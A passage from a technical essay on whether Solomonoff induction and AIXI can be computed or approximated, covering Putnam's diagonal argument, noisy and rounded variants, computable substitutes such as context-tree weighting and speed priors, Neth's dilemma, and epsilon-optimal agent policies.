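A program that only approximates p's probability may never determine which side of 1/2 it lies on. The program can instead choose bit t using an approximation within 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾. The probability of the chosen bit may then slightly exceed 1/2, but this reduces p's cumulative loss by less than one bit over the whole infinite sequence.

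For a predictor that always answers 1/2, with ties going to 0, s is 000000…. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) also uses this example. A predictor that learns does no better. Suppose p estimates the chance of a 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k ones in n bits, as in the urn with one red and one black ball. The first estimate is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. This returns the estimate to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The sequence is 010101…, and the predictor keeps estimating frequencies forever without detecting that the bits alternate.

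p gives each bit of s a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it. It therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most about 2⁻ⁿ, and the infinite sequence a probability of zero. As Neth stresses, this means every computable distribution rules out some computable sequence in advance.

Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M, another program could print the sequence that defeats it. If this second program is 5,000 bits long, then by definition M gives every initial part of its output a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. But M would have to give the first 5,001 bits of a sequence built to defeat it a probability below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

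The defeating sequence is not especially complicated either. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that for every predictor that outputs only a guess at the next bit, there is a computable sequence on which it is wrong every time. The shortest program for that sequence is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for the predictor. So a preference for simple hypotheses gives no reason to dismiss such sequences, at least if the predictor is simple.

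Putnam thought working scientists escape the argument. They propose hypotheses as they go and use the earliest one that still fits all the data. If anybody ever proposes the right hypothesis, they will eventually adopt it and keep it. In an earlier paper, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg replies that this only moves the problem to the source of the hypotheses. If a program proposes them, diagonalization finds a computable sequence that the program leaves out. If they come from something no program can imitate, such as creative intuition, a Bayesian could draw hypotheses from it too. The reply seems right to me about the comparison with Carnap, but it leaves open whether human invention is computable.

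### From distributions to semimeasures

A mixture of all computable distributions would satisfy Putnam's first demand, and its regret against any computable predictor would stay below a constant on every sequence. By Putnam's argument, no program can compute this mixture, as Solomonoff noted in 1964. No computable distribution dominates all the computable ones. M instead mixes the larger class that includes stalling programs, and it belongs to that class and dominates every other member.

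This avoids diagonalization only for the probabilities of whole strings, which a program can approximate from below. A predictor must output the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate this ratio from below.

Suppose a program could confirm every case in which M gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, even if it could never confirm that the probability was lower. A second program could use it to search for a run of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search succeeds because 1111… is computable, and M's predictions converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence. The second program prints that run and then a 0. It then finds another run of 1s that has the same effect after everything printed so far, prints it, adds another 0, and repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many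 0s, each of which M gave a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the convergence of M's predictions, so the first program cannot exist. This argument replaced a longer proof in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

The predictions are still limit computable, but their estimates can move in both directions. Suppose the current estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.008 and 0.010, so the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.8. If programs with a total weight of 0.006 then turn out to print x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to 0.5. If others with a total weight of 0.016 later print x followed by a 1, it rises to 0.75. The estimated probability fell and then rose, even though the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) never decreased.

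M can be made into a true probability distribution by normalizing it, which means rescaling the probabilities of the two continuations at each step so that no probability is lost. It can also be made into one by excluding programs that stall instead of printing forever. Leike and Hutter worked out how each change affects computability.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
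|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁ (lower semicomputable) | Δ⁰₂ (limit computable) |
| M, normalized | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Only programs that print forever | Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Only programs that print forever, normalized | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₃ |

Excluding the programs that stall makes the mixture harder to compute, because the computation must then identify them. Leike and Hutter show this with a universal machine built for the proof. For each n, it has a short program that prints a label for n, then runs program n on each possible input in order, printing another 0 each time program n stops. The short program prints forever exactly when program n stops on every input, and even a limit-computable procedure cannot decide whether program n does so. The mixture keeps the short program's weight only if it prints forever, so the probability of the label reveals whether program n stops on every input. For the two lower rows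 of the table, their proofs that the levels cannot be improved cover only particular universal machines like this one.

Sterkenburg shows that accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate does not help either, because M is not the best of them. With a halting oracle, Putnam's construction yields, for any limit-computable predictor, a limit-computable sequence that defeats it. The same happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so no level contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

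### Putnam's argument with noisy data

Putnam's argument still works, with one change, when a channel flips each bit of s independently with probability η. His original construction requires the exact data the predictor has seen, and with noise the program that builds s no longer has access to them. The adaptation below is a short derivation, not a published result.

Let p be any computable predictor and η any computable flip rate below 1/2. Once we have chosen the first t − 1 bits of s, p might have received any of 2ᵗ⁻¹ histories, each with a known probability. We run p on every history and average its probability of a 1, weighting by the probability of each history. We then choose the next bit of s to be one whose average probability is at most 1/2. As before, a program can do this approximately, so s is computable.

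Compare p with a rival that knows s and η. The rival gives the bit s_t a probability of 1 − η every time, and its expected loss per bit is the binary entropy

$$H(\eta) = -\eta \log_2 \eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

Let a_t be the average probability that p gives to s_t. Then p's expected regret at bit t satisfies

$$\text{expected regret at bit } t \;\geq\; -(1-\eta)\log_2 a_t - \eta \log_2(1-a_t) - H(\eta)$$

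The inequality holds because relative entropy is convex, so averaging p's probabilities before calculating the loss cannot increase the loss. For example, a forecaster who assigns probability 0.9 to the bit that occurs half of the time and 0.1 the other half loses about 1.74 bits on average, while one who always assigns 0.5 loses one bit. The right-hand side equals 1 − H(η) when a_t is 1/2 and is larger when a_t is smaller, so p's expected regret is at least 1 − H(η) bits at every step. The approximations in building s reduce the total by less than one bit, however long the sequence.

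With η = 0.1, this comes to about 0.53 bits per step. M does far better because s with random flips is itself a computable source. M's expected regret against the same rival never exceeds −log₂ of the weight M gives to this source. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, M's expected regret never exceeds 10,000 bits, while the regret of p passes 10,000 bits after about 19,000 steps and keeps growing.

| Flip rate η | Least expected regret per bit | After a million bits |
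|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 919,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 531,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 189,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The quantity 1 − H(η) is also the Shannon capacity of a channel that flips bits at rate η, which is the most information each received bit can carry about the bit sent. Noise therefore reduces the penalty for being computable only as much as it reduces the information available to learn. At η = 0.5 the penalty disappears, because the data are then fair coin flips and a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 is correct.

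The frequency-counting predictor is a simple example. With η = 0.1, its average probability of a 1 is 1/2 before the first bit, 0.367 before the second, 1/2 before the third and 0.42 before the fourth. The construction therefore produces 010101… again. The predictor receives this sequence with one bit in ten wrong. Its estimates settle near 1/2, while the rival predicts each bit with 90 percent confidence.

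These figures are averages over the noise. The predictor p can do well under some patterns of flips only by doing badly under others. It also cannot converge to the right predictions with probability one, because its average probability for s_t would then approach 0.9, and the construction keeps that average at about 1/2 or below.

For a predictor that names a bit instead of giving a probability, the same method produces a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at least half the time on average. Leike and Hutter point out that a predictor that always names the bit to which M assigns the higher probability makes only finitely many more mistakes than one that knows the source, provided the source's probabilities for the two bits stay a fixed distance apart. With η = 0.1 these probabilities always differ by 0.8, so in the long run the predictor using M is wrong about one time in ten.

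Noise does greatly increase the computation needed to produce the defeating sequence. Each new bit takes one run of p without noise, but with noise the 31st bit takes about a billion runs and the 101st about 10³⁰. No physical process is likely to generate such a sequence, and a predictor could do very well on every sequence it is ever given in practice and still fail on this one. The argument excludes only a computable predictor with a guarantee that covers every computable source.

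The noise could also be inside the predictor, which might flip coins before it answers. Legg finds that this changes little, because the program that generates the sequence can simulate the coin flips closely enough to estimate how likely the predictor is to predict 0 or 1, and then print the less likely bit. The predictor is then right about half of the time at best, no better than random guessing.

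### Putnam's argument with rounded predictions

Rounding does not make M's predictions computable, even though a forecaster rarely needs many decimal places. For any δ below 1/2, no computable predictor can give a 1 a probability within δ of the one M gives on every history. Suppose that some computable predictor q did. We could then build a computable sequence s by choosing, at each step, a bit to which q gives probability at most 1/2. M would give that bit at most 1/2 + δ, which is less than 1. But since s is computable, the probability M gives to its next bit must approach 1, which is a contradiction.

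No program can compute M's predictions even to within a large tolerance. With δ = 0.4, a prediction of 0.5 would count as correct whenever M's value lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so a program would need to do little more than recognize when M's value is close to 0 or 1. Even that is uncomputable. The predictions become computable only when δ reaches 0.5, where a program can always answer 1/2 and be within tolerance of every value, so its answers carry no information about M.

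The proof also shows how soon q must fail. If the program that prints s is 1,000 bits long, M gives every initial part of s a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If q stayed within 0.4 of M, each bit would multiply that probability by at most about 0.9, and it would fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ after about 6,600 bits. So q must differ from M by more than 0.4 at some point before then.

Rounding helped with the thermometer because it applied to the reading, and a display with only a few digits doesn't show the effect of programs that halt late. The data in Solomonoff induction are already as coarse as possible, so rounding them further can't help. The tolerance δ applies to the answer, and allowing that error doesn't make M's predictions computable, just as it didn't help with the exact thermometer.

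### Approximations that are good eventually

On the sequence s, the approximation q fails even in the long run. As the bits of s accumulate, M's probability for the next bit approaches 1 while q's stays at about 1/2 or below. The gap between them grows to about 1/2 or more and stays there, so q's error is largest after M has learned the pattern. A defender of Solomonoff induction therefore can't avoid the problem by requiring an approximation to be good only once the data have made the pattern clear, rather than on every history.

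Adding noise to the data weakens this conclusion only slightly. On the noisy version of s, M's probability for s_t converges to 1 − η, while q's average probability for s_t stays at about 1/2 or below. Their average difference is therefore at least 1/2 − η in the long run, or 0.4 when η = 0.1. So no computable approximation is guaranteed to be close to M, even on average over the random flips of a computable source.

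"Eventually" can also refer to computing time, since the estimates of M's prediction converge for any single history. But as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, nobody knows how long the program has to run before its latest estimate is close to the correct value.

Suppose a forecaster runs programs for 2ᵗ steps before predicting bit t. This fixed schedule makes the forecaster computable, so some sequence s defeats it. The program that generates s must simulate the forecaster's entire calculation to determine each bit, so it prints bit t only after more than 2ᵗ steps, when the forecaster has already stopped running programs. M includes this program because it has no time limit. A forecaster that runs programs for longer might well learn s, but another sequence, slower to compute, would defeat that forecaster in the same way.

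Suppose the agent that can buy a ticket for 0.65 before each bit uses M in place of its two hypotheses. Its estimate of the chance of a 1 might go from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, as in the example above, so the advice would change from buying to declining and back. The advice will eventually settle unless the true value is exactly 0.65. The agent could wait until the advice has stayed the same for a billion steps, but this is also a computable rule, and some sequence defeats it. The agent would end up with the right decision if the seller let it cancel and buy again without limit, but ordinary decisions have deadlines.

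Neth grants that an ideal can be worth approximating even if nobody can reach it, but finds it hard to see how to sensibly approximate one that is only limit computable. Extra computing time can make an estimate of M's prediction worse, so an agent that doubles its computing budget can't be sure its forecasts have improved. Normalizing M creates the same problem for estimates of the probabilities of strings.

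More data do not give the agent a reliable way to know when to trust M. For any history x, some program prints x and then 1s forever. The program's length limits how many times M can give the next 1 a probability of 1/2 or less during an unbroken run of 1s, since each such occasion at least halves the probability of the string. A 300-bit program allows at most 300 such occasions. But no general procedure can find a point in the run at which M is guaranteed to give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. If a program could find such points, another program could print 1s up to each of them and then a 0, and M would never learn the resulting sequence. Putnam's original argument required a universal predictor to allow such a procedure, which is a weaker demand than computable predictions, and M does not meet it.

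## Computable substitutes for the universal prior

No program can predict every computable source as well as the universal prior M does, so a computable substitute has to cover fewer sources. Physical limits suggest leaving out programs that remember everything they have printed. These programs generate the sequences that defeat a predictor, and a noisy system of bounded size cannot remember that much. For such systems, a computable mixture can have average regret that tends to zero, even if the system follows an uncomputable rule.

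The short proof below is unpublished, but its main idea is standard. Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that a mixture over a countable list of sources can also predict sources that are not on the list. For example, a mixture over coins with rational biases can learn the bias of any coin. Ryabko's results cover data with finitely many possible values, whereas the data here are real numbers.

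### A mixture over simple maps

Let the state x be a point on a circle of circumference 1. The agent observes x exactly at every step, and the next state is f(x) plus independent noise. The map f is continuous but unknown. The noise has a continuous density p that is positive everywhere on the circle, such as a bell curve of size σ wrapped around it.

The agent's hypotheses are simple maps g. Each has rational values at finitely many rational points and interpolates linearly between them, so a program can list all these maps and give them positive weights w(g) that add up to one. Starting from x₀, the mixture gives a sequence of states the density

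$$\xi(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \sum_g w(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p\big(x_t - g(x_{t-1})\big)$$

If a program can compute the density p, it can also compute this sum. Because p never exceeds some bound P, the maps that the program has not reached yet can add at most Pⁿ times their total weight.

An uncomputable f is not on the list, but some simple map is as close to it as we like at every point. Since p is continuous and never reaches zero on the circle, a small enough change in the map changes log₂ p by very little everywhere. For any γ > 0, the list therefore includes a map g for which log₂ p(y − f(x)) and log₂ p(y − g(x)) differ by at most γ for all x and y. Dominance then bounds the mixture's regret against a rival that knows f:

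$$\text{regret after } n \text{ steps} \;\leq\; -\log_2 w(g) + \gamma n$$

Dividing by n makes the first term tend to zero as n grows, so the average regret eventually falls below any number greater than γ. Since γ can be as small as we like, the expected average regret tends to zero. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar bound on squared prediction errors, in which each hypothesis also contributes one term for its weight and one for its distance from the truth.

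Suppose f sends every state to h, the number whose digits record which programs halt. No program can compute this f, but the mixture learns it because each reading is h plus noise. It learns slowly. With σ = 0.01, it takes about 110 million readings for the error in their average to fall to one unit in the tenth base-4 digit.

The rate is easy to work out if f never stretches distances by more than a factor of four. We can then use about 8/a bits to describe a map that is within a of f everywhere, by recording at each of 4/a points whether the value rises, falls or stays the same. If the noise is Gaussian, using this map instead of f increases the prediction loss by at most a²/(2σ² ln 2) bits per step on average. With σ = 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

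| Error of g, at most | Bits to describe g | Cost per step, in bits | Average regret after 10⁴ steps | After 10⁶ steps | After 10⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 0.0072 | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.0073 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 0.00007 | 8.0 | 0.080 | 0.0009 |

All these bounds apply to the same mixture, so the smallest figure in each column is the tightest bound. A coarse map is good enough for small n, and as n grows, the accuracy of finer maps outweighs their longer descriptions. With the best g for each n, the bound on total regret grows as the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many steps multiplies it by ten.

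The agent does not have to know p, because the list can pair each map with simple positive densities that come close to p. It also does not have to see the whole state, provided it knows the error density of its instrument. The densities under f and g differ by a factor of at most 2^(γn) on every possible path, so the same bound holds after averaging over the paths that the agent cannot see.

Noise spread evenly between −σ and σ has zero density outside that range, so a slightly wrong map would rule out some readings that can occur. Pairing the map with a slightly wider spread solves this. Making the spread 1 percent wider adds about 0.014 bits of log loss per step.

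Low regret also leads to good decisions. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) shows that if a predictor's expected logarithmic regret grows more slowly than n, the average extra loss from acting on its predictions tends to zero, both in expectation and with high probability.

### Why the diagonal argument does not apply

Because the mixture is computable, Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that defeats it, but no noisy system of this kind produces that sequence. The program that generates it computes each new value by running the predictor on all the earlier ones, so it needs the whole history. In the noisy system, the next state depends on the past only through the present state. On the circle with σ = 0.01, the present state passes at most about five bits to the next, far too few to record what the mixture has learned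 from a million readings.

In the noisy-data version of Putnam's argument, the program that generated the data kept an exact memory. Here the noise disturbs that memory.

### What the mixture gives up

M's total regret against any computable source stays below a constant. The new mixture's total regret is bounded this way only if f is on its list. Otherwise it may grow forever, though more and more slowly. The mixture's advantage is that a program can compute it. It covers no maps that M misses, not even uncomputable ones. Once the readings are rounded and written out in bits, the mixture is itself one of M's hypotheses, so M's total loss exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant.

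The mixture is also not guaranteed to predict well when the source has unlimited memory, such as a computer that keeps adding reliable storage. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes an uncountable model class for which every Bayesian mixture has an average regret that stays above a positive constant on some source outside the class, although another predictor does as well as the best member of the class on every source. That cannot happen here, because the bound above holds on every sequence of states, whatever produced it, so the mixture does almost as well on average as the best continuous map. But even the best map may predict badly when the source has a long memory.

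A larger class could help only up to a point. Ryabko proves that one predictor can do about as well, on average, as every finite-memory predictor on any data, but that no predictor can do the same against all stationary predictors, whose probabilities do not depend on when the sequence starts.

The class leaves out any world that contains a predictor as rich as the mixture. To keep improving, the mixture has to store ever more precise information about f, which a bounded noisy system cannot do. An agent that uses this mixture therefore has no accurate hypothesis about a world that includes a copy of the agent.

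### Context trees

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is a finite-memory mixture used in practice, for example to compress data. It predicts each bit from the few bits before it, called its context. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how far back to look, perhaps one bit if the last bit was a 1 and three bits if it was a 0. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context so far, the estimated chance that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

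On the sequence 010101…, the estimate of the predictor that only counts frequencies stays near 1/2. A tree that uses the previous bit keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. After nine 0s, each followed by a 1, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to a 1 following the next 0.

There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ trees that look back at most ten bits, but the program can average over all of them without listing any. For each context c, it computes

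$$P_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{count}}(c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{0c}\,P_{1c}$$

Here P_count(c) is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed c. The other term covers the trees that look one bit further back and so split c into the contexts 0c and 1c. The longest contexts use only the counting rule. A new bit affects only eleven contexts, so each update takes eleven short calculations.

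Veness and colleagues built an agent by replacing AIXI's mixture over programs with such a mixture. Their agent treats its own actions as part of the context and uses a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward. To choose an action, it samples possible futures from the mixture and spends most of its samples on the actions that look best so far. They prove that its predictions converge on average in environments where the next observation depends, by a fixed rule, on a limited number of recent rounds.

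As with the maps, total regret can grow without limit. A context's true probability can be any real number, and learning it adds about half of log₂ n bits of regret after n visits, or roughly 10 bits after a million. This is much less than the regret from learning a whole continuous map, since each context has only one unknown number.

The depth limit excludes even some very simple sequences, such as the whole numbers written in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A short program can generate this sequence, and M learns to predict it. But in the long run, every block of a given length occurs in it as often as in coin flips, so context trees that look back at most ten bits eventually do no better than chance.

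### Networks that imitate Solomonoff induction

Researchers have also tried to approximate M by training neural networks on the output of random programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the next symbol in the output of programs written in a very small programming language. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. With enough data and an ideal network, this training would produce the predictions of a truncated version of M. The truncated version is computable because it covers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps.

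Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained some networks on data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting is the optimal predictor, to test whether networks can learn to act as Bayesian mixtures. The largest transformers and LSTMs, another type of network, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the researchers cannot guarantee that any of their networks is universal, and Putnam's argument implies that none can be, because a trained network is a computable predictor.

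A network can nevertheless do very well on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total loss, on sequences drawn from the exact mixture it approximates, exceeds the mixture's own by at most B bits. The predictor's extra squared error, averaged over sources according to their weights in the mixture, is then at most about 0.7B. For a single source of weight w, it can be as large as B/w, up to a constant factor.

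A predictor can predict badly after rare histories while barely raising its average loss. Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and B, the limit on extra expected loss, is 0.01 bits. An approximation could assign probability 1/2 to each of the next 10,000 bits after that string, and its expected loss would rise by less than B. But if the true source is a program whose output always begins with that string, all 10,000 predictions are useless.

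No computable predictor can satisfy Li and Teng's guarantees for an unlimited number of steps. Those guarantees imply a finite total squared error on every computable source, but the error is infinite on the sequence from Putnam's construction. For a computable predictor, B must therefore grow without limit as the sequences get longer. This may matter little to someone who only needs predictions for sequences of a fixed length.

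### Limits on running time

A limit on running time also makes the prior computable, without any noise or rounding. The speed prior of Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, divides each program's weight by the time it takes to print the string:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\text{ begins with } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here p is a program, as in the definition of M, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Programs that need more than a million steps contribute less than a millionth in total. A similar bound covers very long programs, because a machine needs time to read them. So the computation can stop with a known bound on the error, which is impossible for M because slow programs keep their full weight.

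Filan and colleagues prove that this prior predicts every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Its expected logarithmic regret over n symbols grows at most in proportion to log n. The number of wrong guesses it makes on a deterministic sequence has the same bound if a program can print the sequence in polynomial time.

Diagonalization also applies to this speed prior. If a program could compute it in polynomial time, another program could use it to print, also in polynomial time, a sequence that defeats its predictions. The speed prior would have to predict that sequence, which is a contradiction. Computing it therefore takes longer than any polynomial, and the best known method takes doubly exponential time. The original speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, takes only exponential time, but Filan and colleagues' proof that it predicts well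 covers only deterministic sequences.

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable agent that considers only policies of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. It accepts a policy's estimate of its future reward only if it has a proof that the estimate is not too high. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps per round, which is about 10³⁰ × t steps when l is 100.

### Neth's dilemma

All these substitutes depend on choices, such as a list of maps, a depth limit or a programming language, and M itself depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten 0s, the prior for one machine may predict another 0, while the prior for a machine designed so that a very short program prints ten 0s and then 1s may predict a 1. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the search for a natural universal machine the field's most important open problem, and probably its hardest.

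Defenders of M usually reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Each Solomonoff prior dominates every other one, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that two such priors almost surely come to agree, even about events in the distant future. Defenders answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that programs can approximate it.

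Neth argues that these two replies cannot be combined, because the exact priors converge but are uncomputable, and their computable approximations need not converge. Every computable distribution rules out some computable sequence, so two approximations may rule out different ones, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that in such cases one of the two distributions must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

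Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some universal machine and some finite limits. The two simple predictors from earlier, frequency counting and a context tree that looks back one bit, therefore both count as approximations, even though on 010101… the first stays near 1/2 forever while the second approaches certainty.

Accepting only approximations that rule out the same events would restore convergence. But Neth notes that they would then all exclude some computable sequences from the start, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Neth also considers the reply that the exact M is the agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can only represent and act on a computable one.

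### A reply for noisy worlds

The best reply is to specify which worlds the approximation must cover instead of requiring convergence on every computable source. For noisy systems of bounded size, any mixture over a set of simple maps that can approximate every continuous map has an average regret that tends to zero, whatever its initial weights. The predictions of these mixtures approach the true probabilities on average, and so they approach each other. Within this class of systems, a prior can be computable and the effect of its arbitrary weights on predictions can still fade on average.

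But this agreement is weaker than what Blackwell and Dubins proved for exact priors. Suppose f sends every state to a fixed point c. One agent considers only rational values of c, and another considers only values that are √2 plus a rational number. The long-run average of the readings will equal c, so each agent gives probability zero to the averages the other expects. They disagree as much as possible in Nielsen and Stewart's sense, however much data they see. Yet after 10,000 readings with σ = 0.01, both estimate c to within about 0.0001 and make almost the same prediction for the next reading.

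For an agent that bets only on the next reading, the lasting disagreement has no practical effect. Ryabko regards agreement about the whole infinite future as too strict a standard, since no single predictor achieves it even for the class of all biased coins. So convergence on average is enough for an agent that only needs forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead.

The reply concedes Neth's main point, because it assumes something about the world beyond its computability. But this assumption is about physics, and evidence about noise and memory bears on it. Someone who wants a prior that works in every computable world still faces the dilemma.

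The reply is also weak in the short run. If one agent's weights give the right map a code a million bits longer than another agent's do, the first agent's average regret may stay near one bit per step for the first million steps. For trained predictors, Li and Teng bound the effect of changing the universal machine. If a program of c bits can translate between the old machine and the new one, the bound on the average extra error is proportional to c + 4ᶜB, where B is again the excess loss in training. A ten-bit translator multiplies B by about a million, and a 100-bit translator multiplies it by about 10⁶⁰, a factor that no realistic amount of training could offset.

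The guarantee is even weaker in high-dimensional worlds. On the circle, a hundred points are enough for a rough description of f. In ten dimensions, the same spacing requires 10²⁰ points, and an agent taking a billion readings per second would need about 3,000 years to receive one reading per point. An agent can learn much faster if f has a short formula and the agent's prior favours short formulas. But which formulas are short depends on the language, so the choice of machine still matters for any realistic amount of data.

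## AIXI with nearly optimal actions

Unlike a predictor, which has to output a probability, an agent only has to output an action. The right action can be obvious even when the probabilities are uncertain, so AIXI might be easier to approximate than its prior, especially if it may take any action whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. For an agent that lives forever, suppose that a reward in round k counts with weight d_k, and that the weights from round t onwards add up to D_t. After a history h of t − 1 rounds, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected discounted reward:

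$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{D_t}\sum_{k \geq t} d_k \sum_{e_t \ldots e_k} r_k\; \nu(e_t \ldots e_k \mid h,\, a_t \ldots a_k)$$

Here e_k is the observation and reward in round k, and π chooses the actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. An agent that knows ν takes the action with the highest value, assuming its later actions will also be optimal. AIXI does the same but uses its mixture over all environments in place of ν.

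### Why ties cause trouble

Suppose an agent sees a number n and must then make a permanent choice between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. The right button gives the same reward while a machine runs program n, one step per round. If program n halts, the right button gives a reward of 1 in every later round. The rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The left button therefore has a value of 1/2. The right button has a value of 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ if program n halts at step k, or exactly 1/2 if it never halts.

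A program can compute both values to any accuracy, because the rounds after the twentieth have a total weight of less than a millionth. But if the agent presses left when the values are equal, it presses right if and only if program n halts. No finite computation can confirm in general that two values are equal, since a longer one might still find a difference.

In this example the agent could avoid the problem by always pressing right, which is never worse. That no longer works if the right button gives more reward when program n halts and prints a 1, and the left button gives more when it halts and prints a 0. If some program computed an optimal choice for every n, another program could look up its own number, compute which button the agent would press on seeing that number, and print the digit that makes the other button better. So no program can choose optimally for every n, however it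 breaks ties.

The same thing happens in ordinary optimization. A single program can compute the minimum value of any computable continuous function on a rectangle, as *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) explains. But the point where such a function reaches its minimum can be uncomputable, a result that *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) credits to Ernst Specker.

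With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the agent can choose between the two buttons by running program n for five steps. If the program is still running, the agent can press either button, because a later halt would make the buttons' values differ by less than 0.01.

### How much a tolerance gains

Leike and Hutter compare three agents. AIMU knows its environment, which is computable and always responds. AINU also knows its environment, but the environment may stall, so a program can only approximate its probabilities from below. AIXI does not know its environment, so it uses the mixture. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value after every history.

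| Agent | Environment | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Known, always responds | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| AINU | Known, may stall | Δ⁰₃, at least as hard as Π⁰₂ in some environment | Δ⁰₂, at least as hard as Σ⁰₁ in some environment |
| AIXI | Unknown | Δ⁰₃, at least as hard as Σ⁰₁ for some universal machine | Δ⁰₂, at least as hard as Σ⁰₁ for some universal machine |

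The Δ levels are upper bounds, and in each row the tolerance lowers them by exactly one level.

For AIMU, a program can compute the values, so only ties are a problem. An agent that prefers left in a tie can start with left as its guess and switch if right turns out to be better, which makes its choice limit computable. To find an ε-optimal action, a program can ignore the distant future, compute each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. If each round counts 99 percent as much as the one before and ε = 0.01, the rounds after the next 528 change the value by less than ε/2. The calculation is computable but far too slow to run, because two actions and two possible responses per round give about 10³¹⁸ histories of that length.

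Small losses can also add up, because the agent chooses in every round. With the same discounting, a loss of ε per choice could add up to 100ε. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance in every round and does not address this, but an easy fix is to allow a loss of ε/2 in the first round, ε/4 in the second, and so on, which keeps the total to at most ε.

Discounting is essential for approximating the best reward in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the world has hidden states and the agent receives only signals about them. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that a program can compute the best discounted reward in such models to any accuracy. Deciding whether that reward exceeds a given threshold is harder, because the paper's program can confirm that it does but can't always confirm that it doesn't. If the agent instead maximizes its average reward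 over an infinite run, no program can even approximate the best value, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011).

For AINU, the values are only limit computable, and Leike and Hutter prove that choosing an exactly optimal action can be harder still. Their environment works roughly as follows. The agent sees a number n and is in one of infinitely many worlds, where world i has probability 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The left button gives reward 1 forever in every world. The right button gives reward 1 forever in world i if program n stops on input i, and otherwise the world stalls. The buttons therefore have equal value exactly when program n stops on every input. An optimal agent that prefers the right button in a tie presses it only in that case, so its choice decides a Π⁰₂ question that no limit-computable procedure can decide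 for every n.

With ε = 0.01, only the first seven inputs matter, because the remaining worlds have a total probability of 1/128. That leaves seven halting questions, and a program's guesses about them eventually stop changing.

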